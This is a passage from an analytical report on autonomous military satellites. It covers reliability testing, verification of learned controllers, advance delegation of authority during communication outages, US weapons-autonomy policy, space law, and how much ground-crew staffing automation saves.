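A single successful mission rules out only failure rates of 95 percent or more. If one mission in the series fails, the number of missions needed to meet the 1 percent failure-rate standard rises to about 473. Strictly speaking, a major software update restarts the count because the earlier missions tested a different program.

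Shorter tests are not a full substitute. About 54,000 one-day runs would add up to 150 satellite-years, but they would not reveal a memory that fills up over three months or a bearing that wears out in four. Testing many satellites at once has a similar weakness. They all run the same software, so an unusually strong solar storm could make them fail together, and if no such storm occurs during the trials, the results will overstate the satellites' reliability.

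Engineers approve conventional satellites without 300 trial missions, relying on tests of individual parts, analysis and experience with similar designs, so it would be unfair to hold only autonomous satellites to this standard. The acceptable risk also depends on the alternative. In Woo and Buckwalter's simulations, a geostationary satellite with stored burns stayed in its slot for 42 days at most. A commander who expected a longer outage might accept a 10 percent chance of failure, and demonstrating that level of reliability would take 29 missions.

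### What simulation can add

Whitney, then at the University of Florida, and Melville of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) trained a network to choose among three actions for a small CubeSat called LIME: drift, turn the solar panels to the Sun, or slow down the reaction wheels. Each training run covered six months of simulated operations and ended early if the battery emptied or the wheels reached their maximum speed. All the training ran on one desktop computer, so simulating 300 missions would be easy and simulating 300,000 would be possible.

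The results apply only to the simulated satellite. If 5 percent of real missions fail for a reason that the simulation leaves out, a million simulated missions will not reveal it. InnoCube's slow wheels and the wrong time stamps in Starling's navigation test were surprises of this kind. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving there are none. To find them, engineers can add random faults, start from awkward states and search for the combinations that do the most damage.

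Whitney and Melville also fed their network many combinations of battery charge and wheel speed and plotted the action it chose for each. An operator can see from the plot whether a low battery leads the network to charge. Testing 100 values of each of these two measurements would take 10,000 cases. InnoCube's network has 39 inputs, and testing just ten values of each would take $10^{39}$ cases, more than any computer could run.

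### Proof, and what it leaves out

A mathematical proof can cover all of those cases at once. If one unit in a network calculates the larger of zero and $2a - b$, and both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. A verification program can follow ranges like this through each layer to the final command. It might prove, for example, that the network never turns the sensor closer to the Sun when the sensor is already pointing within 45° of it. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the proof can fail even when the network is safe.

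Proving what happens over time is harder. One approach calculates every state the satellite could reach after one second, then two, and so on. If the range of possible states grew by 1 percent a second, after 15 minutes it would be almost 8,000 times as wide, too wide to be useful. A better approach is to prove that if the satellite is safe now, it will still be safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the proof holds for six months as well as for one second. Runtime assurance suits this kind of proof because its condition on $h$ concerns one moment at a time.

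The main obstacle to proving ordinary software correct has been the labour involved. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI language models can now write some of these proofs, which could greatly reduce the labour. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

This could make it practical to verify much of a satellite's conventional software, including the runtime monitor and the program that reads commands. But each proof covers only a specific property. A proof might show, for example, that a program doing one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ruling out Remote Agent's deadlock would take a different proof, about processes that run at the same time.

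Proving that code is correct also does not prove that a learned controller behaves well. The code that runs InnoCube's network mostly multiplies and adds, and a proof could show that it never crashes and always calculates the network's output correctly. But if training had produced numbers that turn the satellite the wrong way in some rare state, the verified code would still command the wrong turn. To rule that out, engineers would need a separate proof that covers both those numbers and a model of how the satellite moves. Chapin and colleagues acknowledged that learned controllers cannot yet be formally verified to the same level as traditional ones, and Djebko and colleagues called for more research on verifying them.

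The specification can also be wrong. If sunlight damages the sensor at 40° and an engineer wrote 30°, a correct proof will guarantee the wrong limit. A proof that assumes full braking power no longer applies after a wheel fails. These mistakes will matter more as proofs become faster to write, because people will increasingly have to focus on deciding what to prove.

### Giving a network control in stages

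Whitney and Melville proposed six steps for building operators' trust:

1. Train and test the network on a detailed simulation of the satellite.
2. Explain its choices in terms that operators understand.
3. Test its connections to other software on a copy of the satellite on the ground.
4. Repeat those tests on the real satellite.
5. Let it recommend actions, with a human approving each one.
6. Let it act alone, within types of action that humans have approved in advance.

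They demonstrated the first four. Their network ran on LIME in orbit without being able to command it, although they described its development as unfinished. This kind of test is cheap and safe, and it catches practical mistakes such as a measurement in the wrong units.

However, a network that isn't controlling the satellite never experiences the results of its own choices. Suppose the crew always recharges the battery at 70 percent and the network would wait until 40 percent. The battery never falls that low during the trial, so nobody learns what the network would do next. Human approval at the fifth step creates a similar problem, because the crew will reject the network's worst choices. Approval also requires regular contact, which an isolated satellite would not have.

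### Practising silence in orbit

The most direct test is to stop sending commands. A ground crew could leave a working satellite alone for a day, then a week, a month and finally six months. The crew would keep receiving telemetry and agree in advance on the conditions that would end the trial, such as a battery below a certain charge. Receiving telemetry does not affect the satellite as long as its software gets no acknowledgement.

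Long trials can find defects that short ones cannot. A 32-bit millisecond counter returns to zero after 49.7 days. If a program then calculates a negative elapsed time, it might fire a thruster at the wrong moment or never run again. A 60-day trial would catch this, but a 30-day trial would end before the counter reset. Long trials can also catch encryption keys that expire, fault logs that fill up and command-loss timers that someone forgot to change.

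A trial that only cut off contact would mostly test a healthy satellite, as Galaxy 15's accidental eight months without ground control did. To test more, the crew could load a fault before the trial and set it to appear weeks later. The satellite might lose power to one wheel, receive a false sensor reading or lose GPS. The crew would choose faults it could reverse and keep the right to intervene.

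Such trials could interrupt service to users or damage a satellite. Operators could begin with satellites that are close to retirement or have a spare nearby. Old satellites are imperfect test subjects, though, because their parts are worn and their software may differ from the next generation's. Cheap satellites in large constellations would be better, as long as the crew could still order them to avoid a collision.

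No military operator appears to have published results from a test that deliberately left a satellite without ground contact for months. Ten successful six-month trials would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 26 percent per trial. They would be much better at exposing common defects. A flaw that affects one mission in five has an 89 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten trials, while the ground crew can still fix it.

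## Who has authority when the satellite cannot be reached

Commanders cannot approve a satellite's actions during an outage, so they have to specify beforehand what it may do, even if it has passed every trial. Changing a heater setting affects only the satellite's owner, but leaving an assigned orbit or jamming another satellite could start a dispute between governments.

### Permission in advance

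An advance delegation needs a list of permitted actions, the conditions for each, a time limit and a default for when contact is lost. For a missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, permission to dodge an approaching object might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Up to three dodges, each starting with a burn of no more than 1 metre per second |
| Conditions | Two separate sensors predict that an object will pass within 5 km, and the new path stays at least 50 km from every other known satellite |
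| Time limit | 60 days after the last genuine command |
| Default without contact | Stay in the slot, and return to it after any dodge once the object has gone |

Before each burn, the software checks every condition. If one fails, the satellite skips the burn and records the reason. A simple monitor, like those that can override a neural network, could enforce these conditions.

A satellite's permissions should last for different lengths of time. It should always be allowed to protect its battery, but its permission to use force should expire quickly. Although nobody else can decide for the satellite during an outage, its authority to use force should only shrink. If losing contact unlocked a weapon, an enemy could unlock it by jamming the control link, and a fire at a ground station could unlock it by accident. Authority over repairs can safely grow, so that after two months the satellite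 might try a risky restart that its crew would normally have to approve.

Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, for them to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander can weigh the letter against everything the crew has seen and heard, but a satellite can apply only the conditions written into its software.

How much authority to delegate depends mainly on what a mistake would do:

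| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Who else it affects | Reasonable authority during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a heater | Usually | Nobody | Standing permission |
| Correct the orbit within the slot | Yes, for a little fuel | Rarely anyone | Standing permission with a fuel limit |
| Dodge an approaching craft | Partly, since the satellite can return but cannot recover the fuel | Its users and the owners of nearby satellites | Narrow conditions and a limited number of dodges |
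| Jam another satellite | The jamming can stop, but its effects may not | The target's owner and users, who may be neutral | At most a short permission against a named target |
| Strike another satellite | No | The target's owner, and anyone whose satellite the debris could hit | None without a new human decision |

The last column is a judgement, and a commander who expected an attack might set it differently. It also depends on the satellite's mission. Restarting a computer is a minor repair on most satellites, but on a missile-warning satellite it could leave a region unwatched when a missile is launched.

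### When another satellite comes close

Suppose the missile-warning satellite has been out of contact for five weeks when its cameras detect another satellite 100 km away, closing at 10 metres per second. It will arrive in about 2 hours 47 minutes. It may be coming to attack or take pictures, or it may be drifting out of control, as Galaxy 15 did. No treaty gives satellites a protected zone, so coming close is not unlawful in itself.

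If the satellite immediately changes its speed along its orbit by 1 metre per second, it will be nearly 10 km from its original path when the visitor arrives. If it waits until the visitor is 10 km away, only 1,000 seconds remain, and the same burn moves it about 1 km. Waiting provides better evidence of what the visitor is doing, but dodging by the same distance then takes about ten times as much fuel.

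The burn also makes the satellite drift along the geostationary ring. Over one orbit of 86,164 seconds, it moves

$$3\,\Delta v\,t = 3 \times 1 \times 86{,}164 \approx 258\ \text{km}$$

or 0.35 degrees. It would leave a slot of ±0.1 degrees in about ten hours. Returning means reversing the drift and then stopping, which brings the total change in speed to 4 metres per second. In Woo and Buckwalter's example, that would pay for almost two years of east-west station-keeping.

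The drift could also look hostile. The operator of a satellite half a degree away would see a military satellite approaching, due to arrive in a day and a half, and nobody could turn it back. The government that owns the drifting satellite could at least telephone the operator to explain.

A burn to the north or south avoids most of this. The same 1 metre per second tilts the orbit slightly, so the satellite swings up to 13.7 km to either side of its old path each day without drifting out of its slot. It would be about 9 km from that path when the visitor arrived. However, it crosses the old path every 12 hours, and an attacker could wait there. If the visitor instead changes course to follow, that shows it is not debris or a dead satellite, since neither can manoeuvre. A good delegation could therefore permit a north-south dodge first, and allow the satellite to leave its slot only if the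 visitor pursues it.

Every dodge uses fuel, and if the satellite has to turn before firing its engine, its sensor may point away from the region it is supposed to watch. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so the satellite could miss a whole flight during a gap of that length. An enemy might fake an approach to create the gap, or do so repeatedly to drain the fuel. Limiting the satellite to three dodges saves fuel, but an enemy who learned of the limit could approach a fourth time.

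A commander can turn these costs into a rule. If an approach has a probability $p$ of destroying the satellite, the satellite is worth $L$ and a dodge costs $C$, dodging makes sense when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a dodge costs 1 percent of the satellite's value, the threshold is 1 percent. Now suppose that one approach in 200 is an attack, and that the software raises an alarm for 95 percent of attacks and 5 percent of harmless approaches. The probability that an alarm means an attack is

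$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 9\%$$

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is high enough to justify a dodge, but a satellite that fired at every alarm would hit a harmless target more than nine times in ten. In a war in which half of all approaches were attacks, the same alarm would be right 95 percent of the time. The correct response therefore depends heavily on whether there is a war, which a satellite may not be able to find out during an outage.

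### Are people too slow?

Kelly Hammett of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office argued in late 2024 that people cannot be in the loop for defensive responses because of the "speed and scale" required. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted satellites to respond on their own when they sense they will be "destroyed, attacked, threatened".

The stronger part of his case is the scale of the problem. One crew could study one approach for most of three hours, but it could not study a hundred at once, and Starlink's record of avoidance manoeuvres shows how quickly such decisions can accumulate. His argument supports automatic dodging well but automatic force much less, because a threat is far less certain than an attack. He does not specify in the published remarks which responses he had in mind.

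*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an essay in The Space Review, starts with a similar case, in which an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit has only seconds to react to an approaching craft. The essay attributes the problem to a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground, and concludes that physics makes autonomy unavoidable.

The signal's round trip takes only about a quarter of a second. A craft closing at 10 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time, and even an interceptor closing at 3 km per second covers only 750 metres. Getting approval takes far longer. If it took 20 minutes, the slow craft would travel 12 km and the fast one 3,600 km. In the case above, if the link had worked, people would have had time to decide.

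The essay also mentions jammed links and slow approval, which are much better reasons for autonomy, but they call for different remedies. If approval is slow, a general can delegate the decision to an officer on duty, which keeps a person in charge. The satellite needs its own authority only if the link is down or the attack is too fast for any person to respond.

According to the essay, the Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 defines orbital warfare but does not settle who holds authority over autonomous actions. It proposes that the Space Force:

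1. Write into doctrine the thresholds at which a system may decide alone, and who answers for its mistakes.
2. Build those limits into hardware and software from the start, because adding them to billion-dollar systems later would fail.
3. Record every decision made without human approval in a tamper-proof log, which commanders would review once contact returned.

### Weapons in orbit and Directive 3000.09

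The United States now acknowledges that it has weapons in orbit. Gen. Douglas Schiess, the Chief of Space Operations, announced on 15 September 2026 that members of the Space Force operate them, but gave no types or numbers, according to Space.com's *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. He wrote in a notice to the whole service on 14 October that defending space "includes operating on-orbit weapons", but again named no weapon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Gen. Schiess lists Space Force priorities, on-orbit weapons*.

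Schiess also wanted people at all levels to make decisions under "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Delegating decisions to a satellite in advance resembles this, except that a human subordinate can notice when the aim no longer makes sense.

The Pentagon's rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision, including shorter testing and less room for human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and public accounts do not make clear whether the Pentagon met it. By law the Pentagon must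 notify Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The 2023 directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover most military satellites. An unarmed missile-warning satellite could make a provocative evasive maneuver without violating the directive. This supports the Space Review essay's complaint about a gap in the rules, although the essay does not discuss the directive. Classified rules of engagement may cover some of these decisions.

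Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, an armed satellite would have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that people exercise this judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon. On this view, an order given before the satellite lost contact could satisfy the directive.

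The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly addressed lost contact. If an operator normally chose the targets of a weapon on an uncrewed platform, the weapon could not start choosing new ones when communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause, so the Pentagon could approve a weapon that does this. Senior officials would normally have to give that approval, because they must approve weapons with any mode in which the weapon selects its own targets, and a mode that begins when contact fails would count.

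A more general clause in the directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator. During an outage, it can only stop. Scharre (2023) concluded in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". His reading carries some weight because he led the group that drafted the 2012 version. But the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could arguably authorise six months. The area is also hard to define for a satellite in low orbit, which may pass over most of the world's countries in a day or two. A commander would probably have to list permitted targets or set a maximum distance from the satellite.

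The senior review takes place before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The directive exempts two kinds of weapon that matter for a satellite defending itself:

- **Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles.** The weapon may attack equipment without a senior review if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A satellite that nobody can reach would not seem to qualify, even if it did while in contact.
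- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.** This includes some kinds of jamming, and the exemption does not require an operator who can intervene. A cut-off satellite that jammed an approaching craft might therefore avoid the senior review, while one that fired a projectile at it could not.

Jamming creates no debris, so it usually makes sense to treat it more lightly than a physical attack. But jamming a country's missile-warning satellite could make its government fear that a nuclear attack had begun. The jammer would still need a legal review and testing, and its use would still require human judgment.

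Other parts of the directive assume that people can reach the weapon. Operators need clear procedures to switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. For a satellite built to work alone for months, lost communications are normal. The closest substitute for an off switch is an on-board timer that disables the weapon.

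The Pentagon may find even ordinary monitoring difficult. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, in which three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey was not specifically about satellites.

The Pentagon says publicly that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report also describes targeting doctrine, revised in April, that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them. A satellite that is completely cut off cannot operate under either arrangement unless a human made the decision before the outage.

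### Treaties and liability

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of space activities, but only for those of companies and other non-governmental bodies. This requirement could therefore affect a commercial satellite that an armed force rents. The treaty does not define supervision or require a constant link, and companies' satellites routinely go for hours without contact. A planned silence of six months would be much harder to reconcile with "continuing" supervision.

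Under the Outer Space Treaty, a government is responsible for all its national activities in space, including its military satellites, and it keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects it registers. Losing the radio link does not change this. The treaty also requires states to show due regard for one another's interests and to consult before an activity that they expect to cause harmful interference. A satellite cannot consult anyone during an outage, so its owner would have to consider likely interference when writing the delegation. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons or jammers.

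Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if the state did nothing wrong. For damage in orbit, it must pay only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

Suppose the missile-warning satellite dodges an approaching object and hits a neutral country's satellite. The convention does not define fault, and software cannot be negligent in the ordinary sense. A claim would probably depend on what people did before the outage, such as whether they let the satellite manoeuvre using tracking data that was five weeks old. The warning satellite's owner could reply that any dodge was safer than staying put. A record of what its satellite had detected would help either side.

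Precedents offer little guidance. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, but that was for damage on the ground. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite collided with a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium, but no government is known to have brought a claim over the collision under the Liability Convention.

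### Can a later review count as control?

A tamper-proof log would make it harder for anyone to hide what a satellite did. One way to build it is to give each record a digital fingerprint that also depends on the previous one. If $e_k$ is the latest record and $H$ is the function that produces fingerprints, then

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Altering any record in the satellite's log changes that record's fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole computer could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the satellite should also store them in memory that nobody can rewrite, or send them to other satellites. At 1,000 records a day of 200 bytes each, six months of records would take up only 36 megabytes. The log would still preserve any sensor readings that were false when recorded.

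Marshall wanted his audit trail to help engineers understand faults. Commanders would use it to decide whether a satellite had followed its orders and who should be held responsible for the result.

Reviewing a satellite's log after months of silence can lead to compensation, punishment or better rules, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action or keep the satellite from repeating it. If a faulty rule makes a satellite manoeuvre dangerously once every two weeks, it will do so about 13 times in six months before anyone sees the log.

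People's control over the satellite comes mostly from the limits they set beforehand, as the War on the Rocks argument implies. That argument is strongest for a missile that flies for a few minutes, because the facts are unlikely to change much after launch. It gets weaker as the time between authorisation and use grows. A commander who signs a delegation in January cannot know what will be near the satellite in June. Narrow permissions help because they leave fewer unforeseen situations in which the satellite is allowed to act.

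A ground crew may still be able to watch a satellite it cannot command. Jamming the frequency on which a satellite receives commands does not block the one on which it transmits, and a small receiving antenna may still work after an attack on a large ground station. People on the ground could then at least warn other governments, and they would learn of a bad rule months earlier than if they received nothing.

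### Orders that are out of date

On 8 January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans, two weeks after negotiators in Belgium had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A satellite in a long communications outage could likewise go on jamming an enemy after a ceasefire.

If a war has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given month, the chance that it has ended after six months is

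$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

A commander who will accept at most a 5 percent chance that the satellite uses force after the war ends should make its permission to do so expire in about 15 days. The shorter limit makes the satellite less useful as a weapon, and an enemy could wait for the permission to expire. Those drawbacks seem worth accepting for jamming or a strike, since either could restart the war. Photography and missile warning can continue, because both sides may need reliable information during a ceasefire.

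Sending a short stop order is easier than making normal contact. At 10 bits a second, a 256-bit message takes about 26 seconds. Each bit carries 1,000 times as much energy as it would at 10,000 bits a second from the same transmitter, so the message is harder to jam. A force could send it from small mobile antennas, through an ally's station or by crosslink. The satellite would have to keep listening for it throughout the outage, even while its main radio checked for other faults.

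### Forged commands

An enemy might try to forge the stop order or a more harmful command. Military satellites normally guard against forgery with secret keys. The control centre calculates a short code from the command, a counter and a key, and the satellite repeats the calculation. It accepts the command only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. The counter prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded genuine command.

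This does not help if the enemy has the key or, like the KA-SAT intruders, can send valid commands from inside the network. During a war, someone could also capture a control centre or force its staff to cooperate, and the owner might have no way to warn the satellite.

Requiring codes from two separate centres reduces this risk but makes it easier to lose control altogether. Suppose there are three centres, each with a 5 percent chance of giving up its key and a 20 percent chance of destruction, with all these events independent:

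| Rule | Chance that an enemy has enough keys | Chance that too few centres survive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one centre can command the satellite | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% | 10.4% |

The number of control centres that must approve an order should depend on what the order does. One centre's approval could be enough to make a satellite stop jamming, because if the order were forged, the satellite would lose only part of its mission. An order to use force should require two centres. Orders to replace the keys that authenticate commands, or to change these approval rules, should also require two, since an enemy with one centre's key could otherwise use it to take full control of the satellite.

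### Taking back control

A crew that returns after months should not simply resume sending commands. It does not yet know what the satellite has done or what it is about to do. A handover might proceed as follows:

1. The satellite and the control centre prove their identities to each other.
2. The satellite suspends any remaining permission to use force.
3. It sends a short summary of its position, health, remaining fuel, active permissions and unfinished actions.
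4. The crew decides which unfinished actions to complete or cancel.
5. The crew downloads the log, checks its fingerprints and compares the satellite's position with fresh tracking data.
6. The crew replaces old keys and orders, then restores normal control one function at a time.

Cancelling everything at once could be dangerous. If the missile-warning satellite has made the first burn of an east-west dodge, cancelling the burns that bring it back would leave it drifting by 0.35 degrees a day. The satellite should finish any action that would be unsafe to interrupt and start no new actions until the crew has approved them.

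In low orbit, the satellite may pass out of range, or the link may fail again, before the handover is complete. The summary therefore has to come first, and each new order should take effect as a whole or not at all. If contact is lost during an upload, the satellite should keep following its old orders, except that any permission to use force should stay suspended until the crew renews it.

A constellation also needs a rule for which orders to follow, because its crew may reach some satellites hours or days before others. If each new set of orders has a higher number than the last, satellites can pass the orders along by crosslink and follow the set with the highest number. But two surviving control centres that have lost touch with each other could both issue a set numbered 12, one ending an operation and the other extending it. To choose between them, the satellites would need a ranked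 list of centres that commanders had agreed on before the outage. Until the conflict was resolved, the safer choice would be to follow whichever order permitted less force.

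## How many operators autonomy saves

Long outages of ground control should be rare, and the rest of the time the main benefit of an autonomous satellite would be a smaller ground crew. The Air Force ranked cheaper operations below survival in 1981. Space Force leaders now have a more pressing reason to want smaller crews, because they expect more satellites than they can staff in the old way. Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force data official, recalled in February 2025 that as a lieutenant he had operated one satellite while the person beside him operated another. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in '23; Now It's Looking to Automate Ops* that this could not continue because there would be "too many satellites, not enough Guardians" (Space Force members).

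### How a control centre's staff adds up

A seat that someone must fill at all hours needs cover for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise the number. Pizzuto and Ziegler (2024), in *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, use a minimum of 5.4 full-time staff per seat. A centre with $s$ round-the-clock seats and $D$ people on normal hours therefore employs

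$$N = 5.4\,s + D$$

people. In the traditional arrangement, as Flores Pozo and Fukuzato (2018), in *Too many satellites to operate?*, describe it, controllers watch every contact and engineers are on call for faults and special requests. Other staff plan the work, maintain the software and protect the networks.

| Job | What sets the number of people | What software can do about it |
|---|---|---|
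| Controllers on shift | Contacts, and alarms that may come at any hour | Run the contacts from the ground, or protect the satellite on board until morning |
| Planners | Requests and engine burns | Turn each request into commands, on the ground or on board |
| Engineers on call | Faults that nobody foresaw | Gather evidence, but rarely solve the problem |
| Software staff | The number of programs and types of satellite | Usually adds to the work |
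| Security staff | The number of networks and connections | Usually adds to the work |

Suppose a low-orbit constellation has 100 satellites, each with four contacts a day, and each contact takes two people half an hour, including preparation. That makes 400 person-hours a day, enough to fill almost 17 seats around the clock, which takes 90 people. Now suppose that ground software runs the contacts and alerts an operator to one in 50, which takes that person two hours to handle. The work falls to 16 person-hours a day, enough to occupy one seat for two-thirds of the time. Someone still has to be there all night in case of an alarm, so the seat takes 5.4 people. If every satellite could operate safely without help until morning, the same work could move to the daytime, and 3.6 people would be enough.

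In this example, ground software saves about 85 jobs and on-board fault protection saves about two more. On-board autonomy would save more if it also prevented some alarms. But a traditional crew spends most of its time on routine contacts, which a force can automate without changing the satellite.

### Iridium and Planet

The best-documented savings are commercial. When Iridium, a satellite telephone network, began launching satellites in 1997, one team planned their activities and another analysed their orbits, both working round the clock. Pizzuto and Ziegler estimate that the planning team had 26 people and the orbit team had 17. By 2003 more than 600 small programs, all running on the ground, did much of this work, and a monitoring system alerted staff remotely when something went wrong. The teams merged, moved to ordinary business hours and cut their routine effort by 90 percent. If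 staffing fell as far as effort did, about four people did this work for 66 satellites.

Planet, a company that photographs the Earth, runs a group of satellites called SkySat. Teams of two once watched every SkySat contact, day and night, according to Planet's *How to effectively operate 100s of satellites* (2022). Software on the ground then took over planning contacts, checking commands and handling alerts. Pizzuto and Ziegler cite a paper by Planet's staff reporting that the SkySat fleet went from eight operators per satellite in 2013, four years before Planet acquired it, to 0.8 in 2018. Manual work across the fleet fell from 16 person-hours a day to three.

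The tenfold improvement came from adding satellites while the team stayed about the same size. One SkySat was in orbit at the end of 2013 and 13 were in orbit for most of 2018, so the two ratios imply teams of about eight and ten people. Without automation, the larger fleet would have needed roughly 90 more operators. Allowing for weekends and leave, ten people together work an average of about 44 hours a day. If routine manual work took only three of those hours, the team presumably spent most of its time on other work, such as unusual faults, new satellites and the automation itself.

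Comparable figures for Starlink, by far the largest constellation, are hard to find. Pizzuto and Ziegler note that companies treat the size of their operations teams as commercially sensitive. They estimated a ratio for Planet's smaller Dove satellites but left it out of their analysis, partly because the company's papers were inconsistent. Their highest ratio was a pre-launch projection from a large operator they did not name. They could not tell whether it reflected better automation, more autonomy on board or simpler satellites.

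The study averages the trends for Iridium, SkySat and the unnamed operator, then applies the result to a future constellation of 330 navigation satellites. The rate of launches makes a large difference to the early years:

| Years after first launch | Staff at Iridium's launch rate | Staff at OneWeb's launch rate | Staff at Starlink's launch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 284 | 350 |
| 2 | 46 | 146 | 146 |
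| 5 | 39 | 53 | 53 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

New satellites need close attention while crews check them, and a fast launch schedule leaves little time to automate anything. At Iridium's rate, the constellation would take seven years to complete, so starting more slowly would require fewer people but delay the service. After ten years, each person would look after about 13 satellites. These numbers are only a rough guide, because such a long forecast rests on two short histories and one company's plan.

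Military constellations may never reach the quiet later years, because their satellites need constant replacement. The Space Development Agency wants 300 to 500 satellites that each last about five years, which means replacing 60 to 100 a year indefinitely. Automation can also speed up the work of bringing new satellites into service. Planet took almost 39 days on average to go from first contact to first image with a batch of 20 Doves in April 2019, and just over four days with a batch of 48 in January 2021.

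### Blossom Point

Blossom Point, a US Naval Research Laboratory tracking station in Maryland, is the clearest military example of satellite contacts without operators. Winget (2026) reports in *Naval Research Lab Tracking Station Steers Space Operations* that it handles about 250 contacts a day, more than half as many as the whole Satellite Control Network. One program schedules the contacts and another, Neptune, commands the satellites. Nobody has to sit at a console during a pass. Staff instead write the scripts that check each satellite's health, carry out safety procedures and run the contact.

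If each contact took an hour of labour, as in the example above, 250 contacts a day would need about ten seats, or 56 people. The laboratory says the automation cuts costs significantly, but it has not published staff numbers that would show how much of this labour the automation avoids.

The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory calls these operations "autonomous", but its description of its Neptune software lists "pre-defined" responses to faults, and the software runs on the ground. People must also keep it working. *Navy asks industry for software development and support*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the laboratory's search for a contractor to develop, support and operate software at the site.

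### From 17 people to three

The most striking military figure comes from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites. In late 2024 T.J. Lincoln of its Mission Operations Directorate said that automation had reduced a crew from "let's say, 17 folks" to three operating an entire constellation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He did not name the constellation or say how long the change had taken, and outsiders cannot check the figure. But it describes a change the NRO had already made, so it is better evidence than a forecast.

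If the NRO filled those seats at all hours, the crew would have fallen from about 92 people to 16. This is only an illustration, since some of the 17 may have worked normal hours. It also leaves out staff outside the crew. If another 60 people planned the work and looked after software and security, the total would fall from 152 to 76, so an 82 percent cut in the crew would halve the total staff.

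Lincoln spoke of automating daily operations, which sounds like work done on the ground, though he did not say where the software ran. He expected automation to matter even more because the NRO was then launching dozens of satellites for a new low-orbit constellation.

Rusty Thomas, the first manager of DARPA's Blackjack programme, suggested that two people could operate a constellation of 80 to 100 satellites, according to AFCEA. He wanted to stop assigning a team to every spacecraft, and his plan relied on onboard software for much of the saving. Blackjack launched only four satellites, so this remained an aim.

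Two employees could fill one seat for only about 37 percent of the year. If Thomas meant two people on duty at any time, the constellation would need about 11 employees, or one for every seven to nine satellites. By comparison, Iridium's planners and orbit analysts may each have handled about 15 satellites with ground software from the 1990s, although other staff did the rest of the work on those satellites.

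### What happens when the ground software fails

R2C2, the Space Force software that plans a series of manoeuvres and uploads them as one mission, is another form of ground automation. Kelly Hammett's office picked 20 companies to work on it in 2024 and eventually wants to use it for every satellite flown by Delta 9, the orbital warfare unit. The office has not published how many staff the software will save.

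R2C2 may lead to more manoeuvres rather than smaller crews. Its purpose is to support satellites that move often to dodge threats, gather data or refuel. If it cut the labour for each manoeuvre by 80 percent and the satellites manoeuvred five times as often, they would need the same size crew. Lt. Gen. Dennis Bythewood, who commands the Space Force's operations for US Space Command, said that a larger fleet does not need a proportionally larger crew on duty, but that orbital warfare would remain more hands-on (DVIDS, *Space Force Delivering in Combat Operations Today, S4S Commander Says*, 2026).

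The clearest published saving from software on a satellite is still EO-1's, at more than $1 million a year. But EO-1 was a single research satellite in regular contact with its ground crew, and most of the other savings with known causes came from changes on the ground.

This matters most in a war, when an attack that destroys a control centre also destroys the software that allowed three people to do the work of 17. A backup centre could run a copy, but if that failed too, the remaining crew would be too few to operate the constellation by hand. A force that uses ground automation to cut its crews therefore needs onboard autonomy more, because it no longer has a large staff to take over.

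### Fewer controllers in a larger force

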